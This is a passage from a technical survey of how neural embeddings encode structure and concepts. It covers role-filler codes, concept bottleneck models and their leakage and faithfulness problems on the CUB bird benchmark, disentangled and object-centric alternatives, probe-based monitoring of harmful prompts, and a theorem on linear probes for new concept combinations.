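The magnitude code depends on feedback as well as on network size. Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks use this code because they have too few coordinates to give every symbol in every position a separate direction. But a network with 64 coordinates that received no feedback while writing its output still repeated every sequence, and a linear probe could read 89% of its embeddings.

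### Do the two findings conflict?

The papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Multiplying a symbol's vector by 0.4 is the same as taking the outer product of a filler, the symbol's vector, with a role vector that has one coordinate, (0.4). The toy code is therefore a tensor product representation whose roles are (1), (0.4), (0.16) and so on. These roles can't be linearly independent because each has only one coordinate, so the unbinding vectors don't exist. If each coordinate has its own strength, as in the third edit, the code is still a special case of the fitted equation. Both groups describe the embedding as a sum of fillers combined with positions, but they differ on whether a linear map can recover the fillers and their positions from that sum.

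The networks also differed. The 2018 decoders received no feedback, and Csordás and colleagues found mostly linear codes under that condition. Zhang and McCoy used decoders with feedback, and some of their probe results look like a partial magnitude code. In the GRU trained to reverse sequences, trained probes read the last number, which the decoder outputs first, with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily to 59% for the first number, which the decoder outputs last. The plain recurrent network showed no such decline. Zhang and McCoy didn't test this explanation, but they note that their equations fit networks that linear probes cannot fully read.

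A magnitude code also makes R² misleading in the other direction. In the toy model, with symbols drawn at random, the first symbol accounts for 84% of the variance and the first two for 97%. An equation could therefore reach an R² of 0.97 and lose everything after the second symbol, a failure that substitution accuracy would reveal.

### Who chooses the roles?

In all these fits, researchers proposed the roles themselves. When a fit fails, as it did for the bidirectional networks tested in 2018, they can't tell whether the roles were wrong or the network uses a different kind of code.

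A good fit doesn't show which roles a network uses either, because the fitted roles may be more detailed than the network's own. When a network represents positions only from the left, two-sided positions will still fit it perfectly if every role with the same left-hand position gets the same vector. More roles don't guarantee a better fit, though. In letter sequences, two-sided positions fitted better with 21 possible roles than neighbouring letters did with 729. McCoy and colleagues (2026) say that finding the roles a network uses would require simplifying a successful equation until any further cut reduced its accuracy, which they leave for later work.

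*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) describes a way to learn the roles. For each word, the role learner computes weights over a set of role vectors and uses their weighted average as the word's role. The learned roles successfully approximated the embeddings of a frozen recurrent encoder-decoder for SCAN, the task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

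A weighted average can blend several roles, which makes it harder to interpret than a single position. One variant keeps only the role with the largest weight, although this was expected to reduce accuracy because the learner had been trained on blends. Another variant uses the learner to label every word in the data with one role. A person still has to work out what each learned role means, as with the unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder.

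In 2026, McCoy and colleagues returned to hand-chosen roles to study how networks represent structure in settings where the researchers already knew which structure to expect. They think the roles will probably have to be learned for more varied text.

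## Predicting through concept scores

Concept directions can also be used to build a new classifier. To identify a bird's species, for example, a concept bottleneck model first uses the embedding to compute a score for each concept on a list, such as "red breast" and "long beak", and then predicts the species from those scores. A user can see which scores led to a prediction and overwrite any that are wrong. The models in this section are all image encoders followed by a classifier, so they provide no evidence about generative decoders.

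### Three kinds of bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the bottleneck into the network. An encoder turns the image into an embedding, the next layer computes one score per concept, and the last layer predicts the class from those scores. The training images need labels for both the concepts and the class. Researchers can train all the layers together, or train the layers that produce the concept scores first and the last layer afterwards.

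Koh and colleagues also fitted linear probes to ordinary networks trained without concept labels. In one comparison, the probes' predictions correlated with the true concept values at 0.72 on average, and the bottleneck's at 0.84. They add that even with a good probe, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only one concept changes.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the encoder frozen and added the bottleneck afterwards.

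1. Find a direction for each concept, either a concept activation vector or, if the encoder has a matching text encoder, the text embedding of the concept's description.
2. Stack the directions as the rows of a matrix C and compute the scores c = Cz.
3. Train a simple classifier on c, such as a decision tree or a sparse linear classifier, which gives most concepts a weight of zero.

Suppose a photograph scores 1.5 for "red breast" and −1 for "long beak", and the classifier's weights for "robin" are 2 and −1. The robin's score is 2 × 1.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 4, of which the red breast contributed 3. This breakdown explains the new classifier, but the frozen model's original classifier may have used the same embedding differently.

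Concept embedding models, which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, give the last layer a vector for each concept instead of one number. The network computes a "present" vector e⁺ and an "absent" vector e⁻ from the image and mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

e = p e⁺ + (1 − p) e⁻.

Because both vectors depend on the image, they can carry information about the species that is missing from p. An ordinary bottleneck passes on either the probabilities, if it is soft, or only yes or no, if it is hard.

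### Accuracy and the cost of labels

The usual benchmark is CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues reduced its 312 attributes to 112 concepts. Labelling all 112 in each of the 4,796 training photographs takes more than half a million judgments. A post-hoc bottleneck with the same concepts needs 11,200 judgments if 100 labelled images are enough for each concept activation vector, and none if the concept directions are defined by text.

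Other methods get their labels from a model trained on images and text. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these methods with a bottleneck trained on human labels, using the same 112 concepts for all. Species F1 measures accuracy by balancing missed and false identifications.

| Source of concept labels or scores | Method | Species F1 | Concept AUC |
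|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images | Simple baseline | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| CLIP | Label-free bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| CLIP, with its scores used directly | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 |

The label-free bottleneck predicted species about as well as the one trained on human labels, although its concept scores were far worse. An area under the ROC curve below 0.5 normally means worse than chance, so the last column is safer for ranking the methods than as an absolute measure. LaBo, which Debole and colleagues treat as equivalent to the text-defined post-hoc bottleneck, did badly on species too. They attribute this to its encoder, the only one not trained on CUB.

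LaBo's published accuracy on CUB is 81%. That evaluation used a much longer list of concepts written by a language model, and the encoders may have differed too. Debole and colleagues suspect that a longer list passes on more information about the label, even if the concepts are meaningless.

The quality of machine labels also varies widely between collections. On CUB, Grounding DINO had an average precision of 97% and recall of 90%. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple objects, the best labeller was CLIP, with a precision of 32% and recall of 30%. The names of colours and shapes are common words, so Debole and colleagues think the artificial images caused the low scores.

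### Correcting a score

A person who sees no red breast in the photograph can change the red-breast score from 1.5 to −1.5, which lowers the robin's score from 4 to −2 without changing the frozen encoder. In a post-hoc bottleneck, however, "absent" has no fixed value, because the concept score is a dot product. The user could substitute the average score of images labelled as lacking the concept.

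*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared how models trained end to end on CUB respond to correction. A simulated user corrected the most uncertain concept first, then the next, until all 112 were right. The last column gives species accuracy averaged over all these steps.

| Model | Accuracy before correction | Average accuracy during correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 67.3% | 96.0% |
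| Concept embedding model | 69.6% | 87.5% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | 69.9% | 98.0% |
| Latent class bottleneck | 72.4% | 99.3% |

The concept embedding model performed better than the hard bottleneck before any concepts were corrected, but it responded less well to corrections. This may be because correcting a concept sets p to 0 or 1, while the vector that the last layer receives still comes from the image.

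In the hard bottleneck, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. The stochastic and latent class models also use the correction to update related concepts. Park's latent class model learns a set of typical concept combinations. Suppose there are two combinations, dark birds and pale birds, and both are equally likely for a given photograph. A black crown has probability 0.9 in dark birds and 0.2 in pale ones, and a black throat has probability 0.8 in dark birds and 0.1 in pale ones. If a user confirms the black crown, the probability that the bird is dark rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82, and the probability of a black throat rises from 0.45 to 0.67. After five corrections, accuracy was 96.9% with the latent class model, 87.5% with the stochastic bottleneck and 76.8% with the hard one.

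*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) adds these dependencies to a frozen bottleneck by training only a small module that predicts how the concepts vary together. Training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original bottleneck. On CUB, the only dataset tested, the module raised average accuracy during correction from 95.5% to 96.8%. A stochastic bottleneck trained from scratch had a slightly lower average, although it did better after the first few corrections.

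In both studies, every photograph of a species had the same "true" concept values, so each correction also revealed information about the species.

### Predicting from random scores

A bottleneck can predict labels well even if its concept scores mean nothing. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues make this objection in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. Under three assumptions, they construct a final classifier that recovers the embedding from random scores and then makes the same predictions as the original classifier.

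- The embeddings lie in a linear subspace with m dimensions, so z = Us, where the columns of U span the subspace and s is a list of m numbers.
- The original classifier is linear up to its final softmax, with weights G.
- The scores are c = σ(Pz), where P is a random matrix with at least m rows and σ is a function that can be undone.

The new classifier undoes σ to get Pz, which equals PUs. Because P is random, the columns of PU are linearly independent with probability 1, so multiplying by the pseudoinverse of PU gives s. The classifier then multiplies s by U to get z and applies G to z to get the prediction.

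For instance, suppose embeddings have three coordinates but the third is always 0. Two random directions, (1, 2, 5) and (1, −1, 3), give the scores c₁ = z₁ + 2z₂ and c₂ = z₁ − z₂. If the original classifier's score for "zebra" was z₁, the new one can compute it as (c₁ + 2c₂)/3. For z = (4, 1, 0), the scores are 6 and 3, and the formula returns 4. If someone had labelled the two scores "striped" and "red", the weights would make red appear to matter twice as much as stripes in recognizing a zebra.

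Real embeddings probably don't exactly fill a linear subspace. If they lie close to a curved surface with few dimensions, random scores can still preserve the distances between them. The number of scores required grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with the embedding dimension. Recovering the embedding may then require a non-linear classifier.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the idea with frozen encoders on CUB, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a synthetic dataset. They trained a linear classifier on random scores, with a penalty that favours sparse weights. As they added scores, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear map reconstructed the embeddings more accurately. The small advantage of real concepts over random ones, mentioned earlier, might grow with a stronger sparsity penalty, because the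 construction generally spreads weight over many scores.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show the same problem with simpler algebra. If F holds the final classifier's weights, then F(Cz) = (FC)z, so the two linear layers are equivalent to one linear classifier on the embedding. On 100 ImageNet classes, such a model was more than 85% accurate whether its concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. A small set of concepts still restricts the classifier, because FC can then use only a few directions in the embedding. With hundreds or thousands of concepts, the restriction may be too weak to notice.

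To fix this, they compute the scores with a small non-linear network. With this network, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points. But accuracy with the relevant concepts was 82.3%, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same frozen ResNet-50 embeddings. Training the last layer to imitate that linear classifier raised accuracy to 85.5%. With a stronger encoder, the gap to the linear classifier was only 0.5 points (96.1% against 96.6%). Tapli and colleagues caution that the imitating models may still leak label information and leave that question open.

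They also propose checking the concept list before training. For each image, they convert the 100 highest concept scores into probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 are equal. On the ImageNet classes, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.50 for concepts from Roman law. On CUB, it was 4.31 for the human-chosen attributes and 4.49 for the Roman law concepts, so the measure barely distinguishes relevant concepts from irrelevant ones on that dataset.

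### Two sources of wrong scores

Label accuracy can be high whether the concept scores are good or bad, so researchers have to test the scores directly. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection faithful if it has the lowest possible expected error on images from the task. They examine two reasons why a projection might not be faithful.

One is that the images used to learn the concepts differ from the task's images. Stripes learned from fabric samples may not carry over to zebras. A standard result on learning from one data set and predicting on another gives the bound

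task error ≤ error on the concept images + ½ D + a sampling term + λ.

D measures how well a classifier can tell the two sets of embeddings apart, and λ is the lowest combined error a single projection can achieve on both sets. To estimate D, they train a classifier and compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is its error rate. D ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess, to 2, when it makes no mistakes and the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. They treat λ as negligible because the concept means the same in both sets, but that also requires one linear projection to work well on both. D is more useful for ranking concept collections, since it needs no concept labels for the task's images and its correlation with the actual error was above 0.9 in their experiments.

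The other source of error is machine-made labels. For linear scores trained without a penalty, they show that the projection learned from machine labels is also optimal for the true labels only if

average of (machine label − true label) × z = 0

for every concept and every coordinate of z. Perfect labels satisfy this, as do errors unrelated to the embedding. If the labeller marks "boat" whenever it detects water, the errors are related to the embedding, and the projection learns water.

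In Elements, the synthetic collection, the known concepts are each object's shape, colour and texture. The researchers trained an encoder on images with several objects, froze it, and added bottlenecks that sort images of single objects into 36 classes. They then compared the usual trained final classifier with a fixed one that applies the correct rule from concepts to classes. All figures are percentages.

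| Images and labels used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Trained classifier | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, a quarter of labels flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
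| Task images, CLIP labels | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 85 | 100 | 4 |

None of the failures were visible in the trained classifier's results. With Grounding DINO's labels, the fixed classifier had an accuracy of 2.8%, barely better than guessing, even though 85% of the concept predictions were correct. The detector rarely found these concepts in drawings of geometric shapes. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model that usually predicts "absent" will often be correct.

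Randomly flipping labels did little harm. A concept that is present is still labeled "present" three times out of four, so a cut-off of one half still works. Strictly speaking, the errors are related to the embedding, because a flip can only remove a concept that is present or add one that is absent.

Two of the proposed measures are less reliable than this comparison. The average correlation between label errors and embedding coordinates was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), which would make it the best labeller, although it had the worst result. The cosine similarity between learned and true concept directions was only 0.02 for the randomly flipped labels, even though those scores were 98% accurate. As with the probes discussed earlier, quite different directions can be used to read the same concept.

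### An audit of the bird benchmark

Training the whole network as a bottleneck doesn't prevent these problems. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) first examines the labels. In the original collection, a single crowdworker recorded the bird's attributes in each photograph. Koh and colleagues replaced these labels with the majority vote for each attribute within a species, and applied it to every photograph of that species, including those in which the bird's legs or tail are hidden.

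The two kinds of label agree for about 82% of photograph-concept pairs. Agreement rises to only 84% for the judgments the crowdworkers were most certain about, so careless labelling is not the main cause of the disagreement. A model that predicted only what each photograph shows would match the species labels about 82% of the time. Bottlenecks typically reach 95%, which they can do only by recognizing the species, or something close to it, and predicting its typical concepts.

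This affects the correction results too. A person who reports what is visible in a photograph would disagree with the species label on about 20 of the 112 concepts, so a real user probably couldn't match the near-perfect accuracy of Park's simulated user.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the species from the concepts people had labelled in each photograph. The best, a small neural network, was 37.5% accurate, far below the 70% or more that published bottlenecks often report. A bottleneck could exceed 37.5% using only these concepts, because some labels are wrong and yes-or-no labels don't record details such as how red something is. But much of the published accuracy must come from something other than the concepts as labelled.

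The researchers first checked whether the models' predictions depend only on the exposed concept scores. They trained linear probes to predict the species from those scores, and again from the scores rounded to yes or no.

| Concept labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | From scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Ordinary bottleneck | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Species | Concept embedding model | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
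| Photograph | Ordinary bottleneck | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Photograph | Concept embedding model | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With photograph labels, the concept embedding model was 15 points more accurate than a probe on its concept scores. A probe on its internal concept vectors recovered the missing accuracy, so those vectors held the extra information. The gap was much smaller for the ordinary bottleneck and could be partly an artefact of how its last layer was trained.

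But the scores also carried far more information about species than the true concepts do. To find out how that information got into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues trained encoders that differed in how much of the photograph could influence each feature. They trained these encoders only to predict concepts, using species-level concept labels, and then fitted a linear probe to the scores.

| Encoder | Area seen by each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
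|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The drop from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information came from parts of the image outside the patch that shows the concept. Some of the lost information was probably legitimate, because a small patch can't show the shape of a whole wing. Other differences between the encoders may also explain part of the drop. When the researchers also trained BagNet-33 to predict the species, the accuracy of species predictions from its concept scores rose to 55%, but concept accuracy fell to 70.6%.

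The length of the embedding can also carry information about species into the concept scores. A score w·z is the product of the lengths of w and z and the cosine of the angle between them. In a standard bottleneck, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores. Fixing both lengths at 1 reduced species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, though concept accuracy stayed near 82%.

Even local scores can respond to the wrong evidence. In the BagNet-33 model trained on species labels, the strongest patch was close to the head 80% of the time for head concepts, but close to the body only 18% of the time for body concepts. The head identifies the species well, and the species determines all the labels, so the model can score body concepts from the head. With photograph labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

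Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the concept's probability fell by only 0.034 on average, barely more than when they blurred a random area, although the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. They didn't test human correction directly. But if the score for "curved beak" mostly tracks the species, a person who corrects it after looking at the beak gives the last layer a number that means something different from the scores it was trained on.

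### When leakage is useful

Many researchers try to eliminate leakage, which here means unintended information in concept scores. Parisini and colleagues propose separate measures for leakage about the label and leakage between concepts. They found both in concept embedding models, which leak information about the label by design.

Leakage can occur even when the concept scores are right. In the Elements experiment, the bottleneck trained on task images with true labels made no concept errors, but it scored 0.56 on one leakage measure, where zero means no leakage. Human labels don't prevent leakage either. Debole and colleagues measured it on photographs of celebrities, using a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.41 for a bottleneck trained on expert labels and ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 for those trained on machine labels.

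Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the evidence that leakage makes models harder to interpret is often inconclusive, and that some leakage is often necessary when the concept list is incomplete. Park's bird model, for example, grouped Brewer's blackbirds with American crows and several other uniformly black species because their concepts are nearly the same. A classifier restricted to those concepts has little to distinguish these species by, so any further visual information will help. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes a training objective that encourages such benign leakage while keeping the model accurate and responsive to correction.

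Saralajew and colleagues accept this argument and regard CUB's list of concepts as incomplete. They ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before attributing it to the concepts. This division of labour seems right to me, but it makes it important to locate the leakage.

Information that distinguishes crows from blackbirds does little harm in a separate channel, but if the score for "curved beak" also contains that information, correcting the score erases it.

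A residual path provides such a channel. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* gives the formula for a post-hoc bottleneck whose last layer receives both the concept scores and the original embedding:

prediction = softmax(W[c, z] + b).

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that giving the classifier z as well as the concept scores c preserves accuracy but makes the model less faithful to the bottleneck. The classifier could rely entirely on z and ignore c. Researchers can check for this by comparing its accuracy with and without the z term.

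As a different compromise, *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts from the embeddings themselves, has a multimodal language model name them, and rebuilds each embedding from a few of these concepts before classifying it. The classifier receives only the information those few concepts can express, but the concept names still need checking.

Hard scores remove the information carried by small differences in probability. In Park's experiments, they lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points on CUB and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Hard scores don't help much, though, if the concept labels themselves identify the species. In the audit, rounding the scores of models trained on species labels lowered the probes' accuracy by less than one point.

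Better labels address the problem more directly. Photograph labels shifted the evidence for body concepts from the head towards the body, and on CUB, Grounding DINO's accurate labels gave much better concept scores than CLIP's. But a labeller that works on birds can fail on geometric shapes, so researchers still need some human concept labels for images from the task. These labels let them measure concept accuracy directly and test how well a fixed rule for mapping concepts to classes works on the predicted scores.

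## Frozen embeddings compared with architectures built for structure

A concept bottleneck trained from the start reserves one layer of a classifier for named concepts. In other architectures, researchers decide before training what kind of thing each part of the embedding should represent.

### What the alternatives impose

A disentangled autoencoder gives each property its own coordinate or block of coordinates. For a picture of a purple cube in front of an orange wall, separate blocks hold the cube's colour, the cube's shape and the wall's colour. Training to reconstruct images doesn't by itself produce this separation, because a decoder can undo an invertible mixing of the coordinates. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unsupervised training cannot guarantee disentanglement without further assumptions. Many newer methods therefore train on pairs of images that share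 some properties and differ in others. These methods are meant to make concepts easy to look up, reduce the need for labelled data and handle new combinations of properties better.

In *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024) suspect that giving each property its own block of the embedding suits neural networks badly, because an error about colour mostly updates the colour coordinates. Their Soft TPR autoencoder instead spreads every property over the whole embedding, using the filler-role codes described in the section on order and roles. A role is a type of property, such as wall colour, and a filler is its value, such as orange. During training, the model processes an embedding z in three steps.

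1. Multiply z by each role's unbinding vector to get an approximate filler vector.
2. Replace each approximate filler with the nearest one in a learned list.
3. Bind the chosen fillers to their roles and add the results, which gives an exact filler-role code ψ.

The decoder rebuilds the image from ψ. The loss includes ‖z − ψ‖², which keeps z near an exact code without forcing it to be one. To tie each role to a real property, Sun and colleagues supply pairs of images that differ in one property and label each pair with which property differs, but not its values. This design adds 1,600 to 13,568 parameters to a standard autoencoder. The researchers trained it and seven alternatives for 200,000 iterations each.

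On MPI3D, a collection of images of objects on a robot arm, it scored 0.83 out of 1 for disentanglement, compared with 0.48 for the best alternative. On Shapes3D, a disentangled autoencoder did slightly better (0.96 against 0.93). The clearest gain was in learning from few labels. With 100 labelled examples from MPI3D, a small model predicted the properties with an R² of 0.49, compared with 0.21 for the best alternative. The slack in the loss also helped, since forcing z to match ψ almost exactly lowered the disentanglement score from 0.83 to 0.60.

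An object-centric model divides a scene into objects. In Slot Attention, the most common mechanism, an encoder produces a vector for each patch of the image, and a few vectors called slots compete for the patches. Each patch's attention is split among the slots, each slot moves towards an average of the patches weighted by its share of their attention, and the process repeats. The decoder then draws each slot separately and combines the results, which encourages each slot to represent one object. Training needs no labels, but it takes a long time. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained their slot models for 300,000 steps of 128 images, or 960 passes through a set of 40,000 images, and repeated this for every data set.

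There is some evidence that slots help with new combinations, as intended. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, trained autoencoders on images of coloured shapes, leaving out half the colours for one shape. Earlier studies had found that disentangled models fail on such tests. Reconstruction errors below 20 are usually invisible. On the missing combinations, Slot Attention's error was 9.8 and an ordinary autoencoder's was 180.

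However, good reconstruction didn't make the concepts easy to read. Montero and colleagues also tested a one-slot version on puzzle pieces in different rotations, and a linear classifier couldn't identify the shape from the slot's embedding. A non-linear classifier could, with 97.7% accuracy on familiar combinations, but its accuracy fell to 49.9% on the missing ones, even though the decoder drew those well. So even when each object has its own slot, a researcher may still have to work out how the slot encodes shape. These tests used one training run per condition.

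Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, represent each word or sentence as its own subspace instead of a vector, whereas all inputs shared the concept subspaces in earlier sections. Broader meanings get more dimensions, and the subspace for "dog" should lie inside the one for "animal". For example, three perpendicular directions could stand for a man fishing on a boat (x₁), a man on a boat who isn't fishing (x₂) and a man fishing on land (x₃).

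- "A man on a boat" is the plane through x₁ and x₂, and "a man fishing" is the plane through x₁ and x₃.
- "And" takes the intersection of the two planes, which is x₁.
- "Not" takes everything perpendicular to a subspace, so "fishing and not on a boat" is x₃.

If P and Q are the projections onto the subspaces for two sentences, the score for whether the first sentence implies the second is trace(PQ)/trace(P). The score is 1 when the first subspace lies inside the second. For example, it is 1 for "a man fishing on a boat" implying "a man on a boat", and ½ for the reverse.

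Gradient descent can't adjust the number of dimensions because it is an integer, so the model weights each direction by σ²/(σ² + λ), where σ is the direction's strength and λ is a small constant. With λ = 0.2, a direction of strength 1 gets a weight of 0.83, and one of strength 0.1 gets 0.05.

Moreira and colleagues trained the whole text encoder on about 550,000 labelled sentence pairs. The new output layer raised the time to encode a sentence from 0.56 to 0.68 milliseconds. An uncompressed 128 × 128 projection has 16,384 entries. On ordinary pairs, subspaces and the best classifier on vectors were almost equally accurate at recognizing implication, contradiction or neither (85.8% and 85.7%). Subspaces did better with "and not", where the area under the ROC curve was 90% to 96%, compared with 49% to 69% for vectors. But this test favours subspaces, because vectors have no standard operation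 for "not". The researchers subtracted one sentence's vector from another's and gave the result to a classifier that had never seen such inputs.

### The case for leaving the model frozen

All four designs need a long training run before anyone can read a concept from them. By comparison, a linear probe for a yes-or-no concept in SONAR's embeddings has 1,025 parameters, and LEACE needs only means and covariances.

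A frozen model also performs exactly as it did before, as long as the projection only reads the embedding. Editing z or replacing the classifier with a concept bottleneck can change the output. To study a new concept, a researcher can label some examples and fit another direction without changing the earlier ones. The Soft TPR autoencoder has a fixed set of roles, so adding a property would probably mean retraining it.

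Developers and auditors use these advantages to monitor language models. A model's internal vectors can serve as embeddings, and the model already computes them when it processes a request. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained logistic probes on 450 labelled prompts to detect harmful requests. The harmless prompts contained the same alarming words as the harmful ones. The probes' area under the ROC curve was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier given only the text, so the probes were using more than vocabulary.

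On a second collection, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes were partly detecting the appearance of harm, much as the object probes described earlier partly detected an object's usual surroundings.

Probes take little compute, so even imperfect ones are useful as a first filter. In preliminary tests reported in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters did better than language models with an estimated several billion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that uses the probe's result when its score is extreme and passes the uncertain 8% of cases to a language model. This system made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

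### A theorem about new combinations

A probe trained on red cubes, blue cubes and red spheres may fail to recognize the colour of a blue sphere. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what the embeddings must look like for such probes to work on every combination. They consider k yes-or-no concepts, a fixed encoder that gives each of the 2ᵏ combinations an embedding, and a linear probe for each concept, trained on only some of the combinations. They impose three conditions.

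- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some region of the embedding space makes the probes report that combination.
- **Transferability:** probes trained on any permitted set of combinations classify all the combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** probes trained on different permitted sets give every input the same probabilities.

The theorem also assumes that the probes learn by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the loss used in logistic regression. The permitted training sets can be either all sets of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half the total, or all sets made of one combination and the k others that each differ from it in a single concept.

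Under these assumptions, the embedding of every combination must be a sum,

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ,

where uᵢ depends only on the value of concept i. The change in uᵢ when concept i switches value must also be perpendicular to the corresponding change for every other concept. In the vocabulary of the earlier sections, each concept has one writing direction that is the same in every context, and all the writing directions are at right angles.

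An example with colour and shape shows why the angle matters. In both layouts below, the embedding is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Blue adds (2, 0) in both, but being a sphere adds (0, 1) in the first and (1.5, 1) in the second.

| Object | Perpendicular layout | Slanted layout |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue cube | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red sphere | (0, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
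| Blue sphere | (2, 1) | (3.5, 1) |

With two concepts, both rules allow the same training sets, which are any three of the four objects. When a straight line can separate the classes, gradient descent moves the probe towards the boundary with the widest margin. In the perpendicular layout, the colour boundary is z₁ = 1 and the shape boundary is z₂ = 0.5 whichever object is missing from training, so the probes always classify that object correctly.

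If the red sphere is missing from training in the slanted layout, the nearest red and blue examples are the two cubes, so the widest margin again puts the colour boundary at z₁ = 1. The red sphere has z₁ = 1.5, so the probe classifies it as blue. Colour is still perfectly readable in this layout, because z₁ − 1.5z₂ is 0 for both red objects and 2 for both blue ones, but the three training examples lead the probe to a different boundary.

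With a milder slant, where being a sphere adds (0.2, 1), the probes classify every missing object correctly. But the colour boundary is vertical for some training sets and tilted by 11 degrees for others, so the probabilities change between training sets and stability fails. Exact perpendicularity therefore depends on the stability condition, which is much stricter than correct classification. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and show that without it, embeddings can support perfect linear classification without being sums.

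Angles between concept directions can be arbitrary, but they matter in this theorem because the margin under gradient descent depends on the input coordinates. Changing the coordinates can therefore help. Replacing (z₁, z₂) with (z₁ − 1.5z₂, z₂) turns the slanted layout into the perpendicular one. Whitening with unlabelled embeddings of all four objects would also make the directions perpendicular.

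Conversely, perpendicular sums are enough to satisfy the three conditions under the same assumptions. Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear probes for k freely varying concepts need an embedding with at least k coordinates, however many values each concept has. For example, an embedding with 512 coordinates can support at most 512 such concepts.

In the theorem, the data for the probes vary while the encoder stays fixed, so the theorem doesn't cover how training data shape the encoder. Like the theorem of Park and colleagues, it requires a linear last step, so it can apply to an encoder followed by a classifier, or to an encoder used alone with probes, but not to a generative decoder such as SONAR's.

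### How closely real encoders fit

Uselis and colleagues measured this structure in the paired encoders CLIP and SigLIP, and in DINO, an image encoder used alone. They first kept only the part of each embedding that the concept probes could read, and whitened it. They then estimated each uᵢ by averaging the embeddings that share a value, such as all the red objects, and calculated how much of the embeddings' variance the sums of these estimates explained.

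Depending on the data set, the sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an encoder with random weights. These encoders are therefore closer to the theorem's geometry than expected by chance, but much of the variance remains unexplained.

Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations in each of three data sets and tested them on other combinations. In all three, accuracy was higher for encoders whose embeddings were closer to sums, as measured by the share of variance explained. The theorem would lead us to expect this correlation, but better training might also improve both accuracy and closeness to sums for unrelated reasons.

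The projection removes everything the probes can't read, so a high score on this measure doesn't mean that the concepts dominate the embedding. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) kept the whole embedding. They predicted the properties from the embedding and also the embedding from the properties. The results below are from their simulation with two properties and embeddings of 1,024 numbers.

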